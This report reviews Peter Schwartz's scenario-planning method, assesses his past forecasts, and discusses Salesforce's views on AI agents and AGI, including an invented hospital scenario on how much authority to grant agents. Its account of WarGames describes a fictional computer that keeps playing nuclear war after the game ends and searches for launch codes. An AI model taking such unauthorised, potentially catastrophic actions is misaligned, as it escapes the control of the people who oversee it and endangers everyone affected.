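# Peter Schwartz's scenario planning applied to the futures of artificial intelligence

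## Schwartz's career and how his scenario method works

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions whose results depend on a future that nobody can forecast well. A planning team writes several different scenarios, which are detailed, internally consistent stories of how the world might change, then asks how the decision would turn out in each. The team uses the scenarios to test the decision, not to predict the future. Most histories of the method start with Herman Kahn, who wrote scenarios for the US military at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s.

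Peter Schwartz, an American futurist who ran Shell's scenario team, brought scenario planning to a much wider public with his book *The Art of the Long View* (1991). He now works at the software company Salesforce, where he and his colleagues write about artificial intelligence, often discussing AI agents and artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks and takes actions for a user, beyond answering questions. AGI is AI with human-level ability across most kinds of cognitive work, though definitions vary. Salesforce sells AI agents, so it has a financial interest in some of the futures Schwartz describes.

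### From Stanford to Salesforce

Schwartz trained as an aeronautical engineer and in 1972 joined the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation in California. He rose to direct its Strategic Environment Center, which studied business conditions and consumer values and built scenarios for companies and government agencies. From 1982 to 1986 he headed scenario planning at Shell in London.

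He then founded Global Business Network (GBN) with Stewart Brand, Jay Ogilvy and others. The Berkeley consultancy sold scenario work and access to a circle of scientists, writers and artists. The Computer History Museum's *Stewart Brand* dates its founding to 1987, while the Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz* dates it to 1988. Schwartz left for Salesforce in October 2011, a little over a year before GBN closed, and is now its chief futures officer. He also co-wrote *The Long Boom* and advised on films such as *WarGames*.

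He was also a founding board member of the Long Now Foundation, which now lists him as an emeritus member. The foundation dates from 1996, tries to encourage responsibility over the next 10,000 years, and is building a clock on the same scale. In a talk there, Schwartz (2003) said that most organisations' long view covers five to 25 years, and proposed thinking in centuries or even millennia. On that scale, he said, a better future is above all one that leaves later generations with more options. He called himself a "realist optimist" and traced this to his family history. His parents survived the concentration camps, and he was born in a refugee camp in Germany.

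Schwartz has been less guarded about technology over the coming centuries than his method would suggest. Harmon (2002), in *Wanna Bet?*, reported Schwartz's wager on a Long Now betting site that at least one human alive in 2000 would still be alive in 2150. Schwartz argued that average lifespans had risen from about 45 to about 85 years in a century and that molecular biology should do at least as well in the next. But the bet depends on maximum lifespan, since someone would have to live to roughly 150, and a rising average is weak evidence that the maximum will rise that far. Schwartz (2013), in *The Starships ARE Coming*, offered four scenarios for star travel over 300 years, one of which allowed for travellers who copy their minds into machines. He then went beyond scenarios and forecast that galactic civilisation was "almost inevitable".

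### What he took from Wack

Schwartz learned from Wack's work at Shell that the purpose of scenarios is to change the assumptions of the managers who read them. People base decisions on a picture of how the world works that they rarely examine. In his undated talk *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, Schwartz called this picture a mental map and illustrated it with a 1701 map that shows California as an island. Missionaries who trusted such maps hauled boats inland over the Sierra Nevada to cross a sea that did not exist. When they complained, the map makers replied that the map was right and the missionaries were in the wrong place.

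His business example is IBM. In 1980 the company forecast that all sellers together would sell 241,683 personal computers over five years; by his account the real figure was 25 million. Because it expected such a small market, IBM saw no point in developing its own chip or operating system and left both to other firms. Nine men with long experience in the same industry made the forecast, and Schwartz blames the error on how alike they were. The story shows how badly a confident forecast can fail. It is much weaker as evidence for scenarios, since nobody knows whether those nine men would have written a scenario with 25 million computers in it, or believed one that somebody else had written.

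At the time, planners usually dealt with uncertainty through sensitivity analysis, in which they projected the present forward and then adjusted the result up or down by, say, ten per cent. Schwartz thinks this takes arithmetic but no imagination, and leaves the mental map unchanged. He holds that scenario consultants have failed if a chief executive receives excellent scenarios and still makes the wrong decision.

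Wack also gave him a way to sort the driving forces in a scenario, which are the social, technical, economic, political or environmental trends that shape the outcome. Predetermined elements are developments already so far under way that they should appear in every scenario. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* repeats Wack's illustration that once rain has fallen in the mountains, the plains will flood. Population trends are the standard example, because nearly everyone who will be of working age in 15 years is alive today. A critical uncertainty is a driving force that matters greatly to the decision and whose direction is unknown.

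Planners who mistakenly sort a settled matter as open waste a scenario on a world that cannot happen. Treating an open matter as settled is worse, because every scenario in the set then leaves out the same possibilities, which gives planners false confidence. Schwartz admits that GBN made this second mistake when it gave Mexico a good, a better and a best scenario two weeks before the peso collapsed.

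### The eight steps

Schwartz sets out his procedure in an appendix to *The Art of the Long View*. Mind Tools, a publisher of management training, summarises it, and FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* adapts it for people who run workshops. Both keep his eight steps in their original order.

1. Settle the focal question, which is the decision or issue that the scenarios are built to inform. Schwartz begins with an important decision and the outlook of the managers who have to make it, and works outward from there. A team that starts from "the future of medicine" has no way to tell which trends matter.
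2. List the local factors that will make the decision succeed or fail, such as customers, suppliers and competitors. The team also has to agree on what would count as success.
3. Identify the driving forces behind those local factors. This step takes the most outside research.
4. Rank the factors and forces by two criteria, their importance to the focal question and their uncertainty. Predetermined elements score low on uncertainty, so they cannot be what makes one scenario differ from another. The two or three forces that score high on both counts are the critical uncertainties.
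5. Choose the scenario logics, meaning the few basic differences that separate one story from the next. With a single critical uncertainty the team gets two stories, one at each end of a line. Crossing two critical uncertainties gives a scenario matrix, a two-by-two grid with four scenarios. Three make a cube with eight corners, which is more than most people can keep in their heads.
6. Write the stories. Each factor and force from the earlier lists gets some attention in each scenario, and the narrative has to explain how the world got there from the present.
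7. Work out the implications by taking the focal question back into each scenario. Schwartz calls this rehearsing the future. A decision that looks good in only one scenario is a gamble, and the team asks how to change it so that it holds up in more of them.
8. Pick signposts: observable events or measures, chosen in advance, that show which scenario is unfolding.

The method most easily loses rigor at the sixth step. Schwartz asks for both imagination and analysis, since analysis alone misses the big surprises and imagination alone produces, in his words, "good fiction". The amount of analysis behind a set of scenarios varies enormously. FoAM finds that a group can get through the procedure in a day or even half a day, and Schwartz (2014), in *The Future of the Internet*, had an audience try the techniques at a single event. A corporate team may do months of research first. Scenarios from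 either process look much the same on paper, so it is worth asking how much work went into the third and fourth steps of any published set.

*The Art of the Long View* leaves the number of axes open, though many people now take the matrix to be the whole method. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a survey of the field, credits Wack with creating the matrix approach and Schwartz with popularising it. It also counts more than two dozen other ways to develop scenarios and says that most practitioners do not know these exist.

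### Why the scenarios carry no probabilities

The eight steps don't include estimating how likely each scenario is. Schwartz omits probabilities on purpose. When managers see that one scenario has a 50 per cent probability and the others have less, they tend to plan for the most likely one and forget the rest, so the organisation is back to relying on a single forecast.

Assigning a probability to a scenario is also logically difficult, because every detail added to a story makes that exact story less likely. The literal probability of any full scenario is therefore close to zero. A figure like 50 per cent would have to cover a family of similar futures, and the team would need to define which futures belong to it. Climate scientists have faced a related problem. Lead authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explained that no method of attaching probabilities to a 100-year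 forecast was widely enough accepted to pass their report's review.

The seventh step does not require probabilities if one decision does well in every scenario, but often none does. A manager may then have to choose between an option that is tolerable in all four scenarios and one that is excellent in two and poor in the other two. It is hard to see how to make that choice without some view of which scenarios are more likely. Decision makers often ask for probabilities for this reason, and critics of the method agree with them.

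### A worked example: AI agents in a hospital

In an example invented for this report, the focal question for a hospital's managers is how much authority to give AI agents by 2030. The local factors include a shortage of nurses, an old records system, the terms of the hospital's malpractice insurance and how much the staff trust the software. The driving forces behind these factors include an ageing population, progress in AI, liability law and the growth of cyberattacks.

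Some of this is predetermined. The hospital's patients will be older in 2030 and agents will be good at routine paperwork, so every scenario includes both. Two forces rank high in both importance and uncertainty. One is whether agents can be relied on with unusual patients, where mistakes do the most damage and past data help least. The other is whether regulators and insurers will let an agent act alone or require a clinician to sign for each action. The two are partly linked, because a long run of safe performance would push insurers to let agents act alone. But rules can lag behind a technology for years or run ahead of it, so all four combinations are plausible.

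| | Agents may act alone | A clinician must sign for each action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents are reliable with unusual patients** | *Night Shift.* Agents order tests, adjust routine prescriptions and assign beds around the clock. Junior doctors get less practice, and fewer people could take over if the system went down. | *Rubber Stamp.* Agents are usually right, but clinicians must approve hundreds of proposals a day. They stop reading them. |
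| **Agents fail with unusual patients** | *Open Ward.* Rival hospitals cut costs by letting agents act alone, and the failures come to light through injured patients. Caution is left to each hospital. | *Long Pilot.* Agents draft notes and book appointments and do little else. Hospitals that signed large contracts regret them. |

Suppose a vendor offers a five-year contract under which agents would run most ward administration and order treatment without supervision. The contract pays off in Night Shift. In Rubber Stamp the hospital pays for autonomy it isn't allowed to use, in Long Pilot it overpays for agents that do little more than type, and in Open Ward it harms people. A ban on agents is little better, because it seems wise in Open Ward but hurts the hospital badly in Night Shift.

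Granting agents authority one task at a time works in all four scenarios. Agents start with actions that staff can easily reverse, such as bed assignments and draft orders. The hospital logs every action, compares the error rate with that of its own staff on the same task, and extends an agent's authority only where the record supports it. Contracts run for a year at a time. In Night Shift, the hospital can expand quickly because it already has the evidence. In Rubber Stamp, staff can use the logs to decide which proposals to read carefully. In Open Ward, the limits protect patients, and in Long Pilot, the hospital has lost little. The drawbacks are that auditing takes staff time and that in Night Shift the hospital will trail bolder rivals for a year or two.

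The managers then choose a signpost for each future. For Night Shift, the signpost is an insurer lowering its premium for wards where agents act alone. For Rubber Stamp, they track the time clinicians spend on each approval. If the median drops below five seconds while audits still find few errors, the signature has become a formality. The signpost for Open Ward is a rise in injuries at hospitals that already let agents act alone, with no response from the regulator within six months. For Long Pilot, it is a regulator withdrawing an agent after audits find repeated errors with unusual patients.

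## What Schwartz's earlier scenarios got right and wrong

Scenarios are harder to check against events than forecasts are, because a planner who writes several contrasting stories can expect one of them to look about right afterwards. In the 1980s, for example, Schwartz had a scenario called the Greening of Russia, which matched Mikhail Gorbachev's later rise, but he also had one called the New Stalinism, in which Soviet hardliners took over. In *Forecasting*, a profile for Time magazine, Taylor credits Schwartz with foreseeing Gorbachev. Schwartz objects to the word "prediction" because each scenario is only one of a set.

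He also told Taylor that the real future is somewhere in every scenario exercise, provided the team has done its homework. That may be true, but a wide enough set of scenarios will include the real future even if the team has little insight. *The Art of the Long View* offered three scenarios for 2005: warring trade blocs, a peaceful spread of capitalism, and a world of ethnic conflict, gang wars, hackers and portable phones. Taylor considers the last the most prescient, but the real 2005 had a good deal of all three.

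Schwartz's record looks more ordinary when he has given a single answer. At dinner on 1 August 1990, a client asked him whether the Iraqi troops on Kuwait's border were a concern, and he replied, "Don't think twice about it." Iraq invaded the next day. One conversation proves little, and the works in which he committed to one story at length are a better test.

### The Long Boom

Schwartz and the journalist Peter Leyden published "The Long Boom" in *Wired* magazine in July 1997, and turned it into a book with the entrepreneur Joel Hyatt in 1999. They argued that new technology was raising productivity, that countries were opening up to one another, which would spread the gains, and that these two trends reinforced each other. They named five waves of technology: personal computers, telecommunications, biotechnology, nanotechnology and alternative energy.

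The central claim, reproduced in Wibbels's *Wired Magazine 1997*, is that growth "could eventually double the world's economy every dozen years", which requires growth of about 6 per cent a year. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *mapping out the next 20 year boom*, the book gave a range of 4 to 6 per cent, along with rising wages, low unemployment and no inflation.

The world economy grew much more slowly than in the scenario. World Bank figures at market exchange rates show growth of a little under 3 per cent a year from 1997 to 2022, so the economy roughly doubled in 25 years. At the article's pace it would have quadrupled. The International Monetary Fund adjusts for local prices, which gives poorer countries more weight, and its average for the same years is about 3.5 per cent. The IMF's figure was around 5 per cent from 2004 to 2007, when the boom must have looked real, but the average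 for the whole period is still below the bottom of the book's range.

Two crashes interrupted the long boom. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, and the banking crisis of 2008 did far more damage to the wider economy. Share prices then rose for a decade, but *The end of the Long Boom* (Dunn, 2022) attributes this to central banks, which made borrowing very cheap and created more than $10 trillion, rather than to more productive workers. Dunn calls the whole idea a "smug neoliberal fantasy", but he has a point that rising share prices are poor evidence for a theory about productivity.

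Schwartz and Leyden did better on gadgets. They expected videophones to catch on around 2005 and Intel to build a chip with a billion transistors around 2010. Dunn counts the videophone prediction as correct and notes that the chip arrived five years early. Their larger technical predictions were less accurate. They expected people to land on Mars by 2020, which didn't happen. They expected biotechnology to lead the second half of the boom, but in 2020 the four most valuable American companies were Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. They also had high hopes for hydrogen fuel cells, but carmakers mostly chose batteries.

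The forecasts about politics failed most often. Schwartz and Leyden repeatedly got an economic trend roughly right but attached a political result that did not follow. China grew enormously but did not become democratic. Russia's economy recovered in the early 2000s, much as they had predicted, but Russia went on to invade its neighbours. In *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Karpf quotes their forecast that American tax revenue would swell by about 2000 and end the deficit. He includes it among the passages that are hardest to read today, which is a little unfair, since the federal budget did run a surplus from 1998 to 2001. But Schwartz and Leyden expected politicians to spend the money on hard social problems, and tax cuts, a recession and two wars used it up instead. In the terms of Schwartz's own method, he and Leyden treated critical uncertainties as predetermined elements.

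Artificial intelligence is not among the five waves. The article's closest forecast was that computers would achieve reliable simultaneous translation by 2015, which was somewhat early. The omission is a smaller failure than it now seems, because the scenario ended in 2020 and AI made little difference to economic growth before then. Even so, the five waves would not have prompted a reader who used them to choose investments or a field of study to consider AI.

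### The ten spoilers

The best-remembered part of the article is a sidebar listing ten things that could cut the boom short. The list circulated so widely on social media in 2021 that Snopes investigated it and confirmed that it was genuine in *Did Wired Mag Publish 'Scary Accurate' Predictions About 21st Century in 1997?* (2021). In *Revisiting the Long Boom*, Kottke reprints all ten and marks seven as having happened (numbers 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10), though fewer qualify on a stricter reading.

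| Spoiler | What happened by 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. A new cold war between the US and China | Largely came true, with a trade war from 2018, controls on chip exports and military rivalry over Taiwan. |
| 2. New technology fails to raise productivity | Partly. US productivity growth was strong until about 2004 and weak for most of the next 15 years. |
| 3. Russia becomes a kleptocracy or a nationalist threat to Europe | Came true on both counts. |
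| 4. European integration grinds to a halt | Partly. Thirteen countries joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013, and Britain left in 2020. |
| 5. Climate change disrupts the food supply and causes sporadic famines | Partly. The climate warmed and bad harvests pushed up prices, but war played a large part in the worst famines. |
| 6. Crime and terrorism make the world pull back in fear | Partly. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to long wars, but trade and travel kept growing. |
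| 7. Pollution causes a wave of cancer that overwhelms health systems | Did not happen. |
| 8. Energy prices soar and alternatives fail to appear | Half. Oil reached a record price in 2008, but solar and wind power became cheap. |
| 9. A plague kills 200 million people or more | A pandemic came, on a much smaller scale. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. |
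| 10. A social and cultural backlash stops progress | Too vague to score. Populist movements won power in several countries. |

Two of the ten came true roughly as written, and most of the others came true in a weaker form. That is a respectable record for a sidebar, and better than that of the article it accompanied. But the list omitted a financial crisis, which slowed growth during the period more than any of the ten did.

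### One story or several

Critics have also objected to the form of "The Long Boom". A futures writer at The Good Men Project complained that scenarios should come in sets of three or four. Schwartz built his method to stop managers from planning around one picture of the future, but here he gave the public only one. The sidebar of spoilers does not really fix this. Karpf, who calls this kind of scenario "just a prediction clad in fake mustache and jaunty hat", points out that "The Long Boom" never estimates how likely the spoilers are or discusses how to avoid them.

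"The Long Boom" called its boom "a scenario, one possible future", and said its aim was to spread an optimistic idea because people without one become short-sighted and mean-spirited. Writing a hopeful story for that purpose is reasonable, but a story written to inspire people can't also serve as proof that its writers see the future well. *Wired*'s cover, however, read "We're facing 25 years of prosperity". Even Knowledge at Wharton's friendly reviewer wrote at one point that the book version predicts 20 more years of growth and at another that it is not a book of predictions.

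Leyden has since treated it as a successful forecast. His biography in Reinvent's *Writing on The Great Progression & Much More* says he "foretold" how the digital revolution and globalisation would grow by 2020. In a 2022 essay that Karpf quotes at length, Leyden concedes that he and Schwartz were wrong about Mars and too hopeful about climate change. He says that all ten spoilers appeared in some form but did not stop the larger story. As evidence, he cites the rise in internet users from 25 million to 4 billion, the growth of China's economy from under $1 trillion to $15 trillion, and the rise in the Dow Jones share index from 5,000 in 1995 to 30,000 in 2020.

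The predictions about the internet and China were successful. The share index is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was already near 8,000 when the article came out. The passage also omits the growth rate, which was the article's most testable claim. Karpf complains that someone who adjusts old predictions until they look right never learns from them. Leyden's next projects partly support this complaint, since they include a forecast of an even bigger boom from 2025 to 2050, with ten new spoilers, and a set of optimistic stories about generative AI.

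Schwartz has retreated from predicting an economy that doubles every 12 years to a much weaker claim. In Open Culture's *How to Predict What the World Will Look Like in 2122* (2022), he expects more "wars and panics and pandemics" but thinks that progress and prosperity will continue in the long run, which few economic historians would dispute.

In April 2008, a few months before the worst of the banking crisis, the historian Niall Ferguson challenged Schwartz's optimism in a public debate. Ferguson asked whether Schwartz resembled the people before 1914 who thought that technology and commerce had made war impossible. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Historian vs. Futurist on Human Progress* (2008), Schwartz agreed that the parallel was worrying and said that Ferguson's book on twentieth-century violence had derailed his own plans for a book called *The Case for Optimism*.

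### Inevitable Surprises

In *Inevitable Surprises* (2003), Schwartz argued instead that much of the future is foreseeable. He applied the idea of predetermined elements to upheavals, arguing that some are certain to come and that the main unknowns are when they will arrive and how they will affect one another. The Publishers Weekly review lists a sharp rise in the number of old people, mass migration to rich countries, continuing terrorism, new diseases and a return of the long boom, of which Schwartz says, "All of them are inevitable."

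Not all the developments Schwartz called inevitable were predetermined elements in the strict sense. An ageing population was, but an economic boom depends on policy, investment and luck, and five years after his forecast the world had its worst recession since the 1930s.

The technology claims can be tested more closely, since Time (2003) reported several of them with dates:

- Schwartz expected widespread fibre-optic broadband by 2015. Japan and South Korea had it by then, but across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, fibre made up less than a fifth of fixed broadband lines.
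- He listed several possible power sources for the car of 2015, including electricity, hydrogen and natural gas, and wrote that "we can be certain that it will be green". In 2015 fewer than one new car in a hundred was electric. Electric cars later took off, so he had the direction right and the date wrong.
- He foresaw quantum computers up to 100 million times as powerful as the PCs of 2003. Quantum computers now exist, but a single multiple like this means little, because they beat ordinary machines enormously on some problems and not at all on most.

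His political claims were bolder. He thought American forces would leave almost all their overseas bases within five years, which did not happen. He also called it "virtually inevitable" that radical Islamists would take over Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Pakistan within ten years. The closest case, though it falls short of what he described, is Egypt, where the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate was elected president in 2012 and the army removed him a year later.

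The best prediction in the book was that another global plague was inevitable. Time's reviewer complained that Schwartz said nothing about its timing, source or nature. That is a fair criticism of the claim as a forecast, since three influenza pandemics had struck in the twentieth century and anyone could have said that another would come. But the claim could still be useful for planning. A hospital or government that had included a pandemic in every one of its scenarios from 2003 would have bought masks, which are useful whatever the virus.

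### The Pentagon's abrupt climate change report

Also in 2003, the Pentagon's internal think tank paid about $100,000 for a study of what sudden climate change would mean for national security. Schwartz and Randall (2003) based the study, *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario*, on an event 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by roughly 5 degrees Fahrenheit after a long warm spell. In the scenario, melting ice and heavier rainfall add fresh water to the North Atlantic. Fresh water is less dense than salt water and sinks less readily, so the ocean circulation that carries warm water north begins to collapse in 2010.

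They assigned specific years to the events that followed. In 2007 a storm makes The Hague unlivable. By 2020 Europe's climate is more like Siberia's, in 2022 France and Germany skirmish over the Rhine, and in 2025 Chinese and American naval forces confront each other in the Gulf. None of this happened. Europe has warmed, and the ocean circulation has not collapsed, although climate scientists still argue about how close it may be to collapse.

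Schwartz and Randall called their story plausible but "not the most likely", and described the risk as "uncertain and quite possibly small". They also reported a warning from the scientists they had interviewed that the effects might be smaller and limited to a few regions. They wrote only one scenario, but this was easier to justify than in "The Long Boom" because scenarios of gradual warming were already common and theirs supplied one that was missing.

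They were less cautious near the end, where they wrote that the question was when such a change would happen, not whether it would. They also described the risk differently to the press. Borenstein (2004), in *U.S.: Climate change could cause global woe*, quotes Randall calling it "an unlikely event", while Schwartz said that it could play out in the next five to 15 years.

The main scientific objection, from the geochemist Wallace Broecker in *Future Global Warming Scenarios* (2004), was that the ancient coolings appear to have been triggered by catastrophic floods from lakes along the edge of the melting Canadian ice sheet. No such lakes exist today. Greenland's ice can still add a great deal of fresh water, but only over decades, so the 8,200-year-old event is a poor guide to how fast the ocean circulation could fail.

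The press then turned the scenario into a prediction. *Fortune* magazine had broken the story with a note that the report "doesn't pretend to be a forecast", according to Boing Boing's *pentagon warns bush* (2004). A month later the London *Observer* presented the report as a secret document, and Democracy Now!'s *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004) reported that the Pentagon study "predicts" that major European cities will sink beneath the sea. Fifteen years later, *DoD study* (2019), a climate-sceptic post on the blog Fabius Maximus, cited the scenario as a failed forecast. The scenario's exact dates probably made this misreading more likely, because they help readers picture a story but also make it sound like a prediction.

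The report had little immediate effect on policy. Andrew Marshall, who commissioned it, said much of it was "still speculation", according to AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004). His spokesman told AP that it did not fully meet Marshall's needs and would not go to the defence secretary. It was the first of many Pentagon reports on climate and security, according to Popular Science's *Obama Orders Pentagon To Plan For Climate Change*, but it probably did not cause the later ones. The Pentagon's 2006 defence review did not mention warming, and Inside Climate News' *U.S. Defense Review Boosts Case for National Climate Action* attributes the change in the next review to an instruction from Congress.

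### WarGames and Minority Report

Schwartz has probably reached more people through films than through reports. Around 1980, when he was at the Stanford Research Institute, the screenwriters Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes were working on the script that became *WarGames* (1983). It was then about a dying scientist and the gifted teenager who might become his heir. Schwartz told them about young people who were using home computers and telephone lines to get into other people's machines, and about the military's reliance on computers. They made the teenager a hacker and the scientist the creator of a Pentagon war-gaming program.

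The film opens with a drill in which missile officers fail to turn their launch keys. The military responds by replacing them with a computer that controls the missiles. A boy in Seattle, looking for unreleased video games, dials into that computer and starts a game of nuclear war. Officers mistake the simulated attack for a real one. The computer keeps playing to win after the game has ended, and starts searching for the launch codes. It stops only after playing out every strategy and finding that none of them wins.

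The film portrays the danger well, since replacing unreliable people with a reliable machine also removes the people who might have doubted a false alarm. But the screenwriters were dramatising known problems more than foreseeing new ones. In November 1979, a training program had put a false Soviet missile attack on American warning screens, and computer security specialists had worried about remote break-ins since the 1960s.

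The film's effect on policy is better documented than that of the climate report. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar, President Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anything like it could happen. The general came back a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers. Officials already knew about the weakness, but the film prompted the president to ask about it, which is very close to what Schwartz wants a scenario to do for a chief executive.

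Steven Spielberg wanted a believable Washington in 2054 for *Minority Report* (2002). Schwartz helped bring together about 15 experts, including architects, computer scientists and writers, for a three-day meeting in Santa Monica in 1999. Taylor credits him personally with the film's talking advertisements, animated cereal box and self-updating newspaper, though with so many people contributing, it is hard to be sure who thought of what.

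Some of these ideas have arrived in altered form. In the film, scanners read the eyes of passers-by and advertisements address them by name. Real advertisers also track individuals, but mostly through their phones and browsers, and the ads appear on private screens. Police forces in several countries use cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. Phones now do the job of the film's self-updating newspaper, while cereal boxes are still ordinary cardboard. The film's central idea, arrest for murders that have not happened yet, came from a 1956 story by Philip K. Dick and not from the experts. Police departments have tried software that estimates where crime is likely, but its predictions are much less certain than the visions in the film. Schwartz returned to *Minority Report* in 2024 in an argument about AI and privacy.

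A film that seems prophetic is evidence that somebody took an idea seriously before it was common. It isn't evidence of how good that person's judgment is, because audiences remember the personalized advertisements in *Minority Report* and forget the cars that drive up the sides of buildings, and because nobody attached a probability to either. Films can also bring about what they depict. John Underkoffler, who designed the hand gestures that Tom Cruise uses to control a computer in the film, later founded a company that sold gesture-controlled computers.

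## What Schwartz and his Salesforce team say about AI

Schwartz belongs to Salesforce Futures, a team that publishes a magazine about AI and business. The articles give the team's view, usually without identifying which parts are his. His own opinions are easier to find in interviews and in an essay on AGI that he wrote with Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist.

### Six futures for personal AI

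In the magazine's first issue, Salesforce's *Personal AI* (2024), the team imagined how AI agents for private life might develop over three to five years. Schwartz is one of the issue's seven listed curators. The team picked three questions and wrote two futures for each instead of using a scenario matrix. It illustrated the futures with invented advertisements and articles.

| Question | One future | The other future |
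|---|---|---|
| Who gains access? | Agents level the playing field. A headphone reviewer with no business training builds a company with six human colleagues and hundreds of digital ones. | Agents widen the gap. An "AI chief of staff" gives unlimited help for $100 a month, and two hours of meeting support a week to people who pay nothing. |
| Who pays? | Advertisers | The state |
| Who provides the agents? | Existing companies bundle agents with their products and take a small cut of every transaction. | Startups do, and people choose nine or ten specialised agents each. |

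Three separate pairs of scenarios, one for each question, are easier to read than the eight scenarios that would come from combining the answers. Futures from different pairs can also coexist. For example, an existing company could sell an advertising-funded agent that widens the gap. But separate pairs don't show how the answers affect one another, and who pays for an agent will largely determine who gets one.

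The sharpest pair of scenarios concerns who pays for AI agents. In one, advertisers fund an agent called Bella, which offers every application in the world with no monthly fee and steers users towards those advertisers. In the other, the state gives citizens a free agent called AIde, with the slogan "The more you use your AIde, the more you do for your country." They use it to see a doctor, pay for the bus, apply for government jobs and report antisocial behaviour. The team thinks both futures depend on whose interests the agent serves.

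Suppose a hotel chain has to decide how much to spend on search advertising. With Bella, it would pay for recommendations much as it pays search engines now, but the agent would book only one hotel, and the runner-up would get nothing. With AIde, there would be no advertisements to buy, and the chain would depend on the government's rules for listings. In either future, it would benefit from prices and room details that agents can read, and from guests who ask for it by name. The team lists questions for businesses but leaves this kind of analysis to its readers and provides no signposts.

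The team assumes in all six futures that personal agents work and that people want them. Yet a few pages earlier it had written that agents must be feasible, desirable and profitable, and that "None of those things are certain." These were critical uncertainties by the standards of Schwartz's own method, so at least one future should have shown agents that nobody trusted to spend their money.

The predictions extend to at least 2027, so it is too early to judge them fully, but some look good so far. The team doubted that Humane and Rabbit, two startups with new AI gadgets, had the data or distribution to beat established companies, and Humane stopped selling its device in February 2025. The team also anticipated advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026. According to Salesforce's *The Agentic Wave* (2025), the team graded its own predictions in October 2025.

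Schwartz's signed contribution to the 2024 issue is a thought experiment about privacy. Because an agent works better the more it knows about its user, he asks readers to imagine cameras that follow them everywhere, sensors that track their emotions and thoughts, and devices that record every word, in exchange for the best possible answers. He compares this to *Minority Report* and says he knows a few people who would accept, but "a lot more who wouldn't". He is probably right about the bargain as he states it, but no company will offer it in that form. People who would refuse the whole package may well agree to it in steps, because they hand over a calendar, then their email, then their location, each for a small convenience.

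### The breakout year

In mid-2024 the team wrote in Salesforce's *Shapes of Work* (2024) that only a few organisations were preparing aggressively for agents. In a June 2025 Straits Times interview, *2025 could be the year when AI agents take wing, says futurist* (Khanna, 2025), Schwartz said he believed 2025 would be a breakout year in which agents started to transform business, government and society. He thought service centres would be the first big use, and said agents could handle about 80 to 90 per cent of calls.

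Schwartz gave the example of his own flight home from Singapore. The Singapore Airlines app failed to change his booking, but the airline's AI agent changed it within seconds and issued a boarding pass. Schwartz was also praising one of his employer's customers, since the airline had announced three months earlier that it would use Salesforce's agents in customer service.

The forecast was right about adoption. Salesforce reports that more than 18,500 organisations have begun using its software to become "Agentic Enterprises", and in December 2025 it described its agent product, Agentforce, as its fastest-growing ever. Semjonova (2026), in *What Salesforce Learnt About AI in 2025*, calls 2025 "the year of the agent". Evidence of transformation is harder to find. In its own review of the year, Salesforce admitted that employees were spending hours checking low-quality AI output and that many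 technology chiefs still hesitated to let agents act alone.

Schwartz's figure for service calls was too high for 2025. In September of that year Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said that agents were handling about half of the company's customer conversations. Schwartz's number looks like a test result, although accuracy is a different measure from the share of calls that agents can handle. A practitioner told the trade publication Salesforce Ben that customers' agents typically score between the high 80s and 90 per cent for accuracy in tests, then drop to 50 or 60 per cent when they go live. Salesforce's own Help Agent also lost accuracy after its launch, and the company has since moved some of the work from language models to fixed rules.

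Agents have improved since then, and Salesforce's latest release moves them from single tasks to whole workflows, according to Futurum's *Salesforce Winter ’27*. But Futurum found that 73.1 per cent of 833 software decision makers rated agents a high priority, down from 86.6 per cent in the first half of 2026. In CX Today's *Salesforce Futures VP*, Mick Costigan, who runs the Futures team, gives a plausible reason for slow adoption. He says models may be improving exponentially, but companies still have to sort out their data, tools and interfaces, and saving one employee time does not automatically make the whole organisation more productive.

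### The essay on AGI

Savarese and Schwartz published their Salesforce essay *Artificial General Intelligence* by early 2024. They defined AGI as combining a person's capacity to learn, converse and plan with the speed, memory and reliability of a powerful computer, a higher bar than human-level ability. They thought the best language models were still far from this and described four missing abilities.

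One was learning in real time. A person can learn something permanently from a single conversation, while a language model needed expensive retraining. Agents have since worked around this by keeping notes between sessions and looking things up, but in most products the underlying model does not change with use.

Savarese and Schwartz also expected AGI to choose what to learn, like an ambitious adult rather than a pupil who depends on a teacher. AI has since come much closer to this. Agents now plan their own searches and experiments, and Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August.

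The two men called the models "only accidentally empathetic", but the models may already have been better at understanding other minds than this suggests. In May 2024, researchers reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, though it did worse at recognising a faux pas. These tests measure whether a model can work out what somebody thinks, which is only part of empathy.

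The last missing ability was embodiment, meaning experience of a physical or virtual world. Schwartz's team gives the example of slicing a vegetable, which takes touch, sight, a little fear of the blade and an understanding of cause and effect. Robots still struggle with kitchen work, but driving has become easier to automate. The trade publication HR Dive notes that Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities.

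Most of the essay describes benefits. AI would free at least a day a week for every health worker by doing the paperwork, sensors would detect the first cancer cells, and AGI would manage traffic, supply chains and power grids. It would also write sequels to people's favourite films and perhaps become their friend. Savarese and Schwartz say all this depends on the right safeguards, but they don't describe a future in which those safeguards fail. Schwartz had also built "The Long Boom" around a single optimistic scenario.

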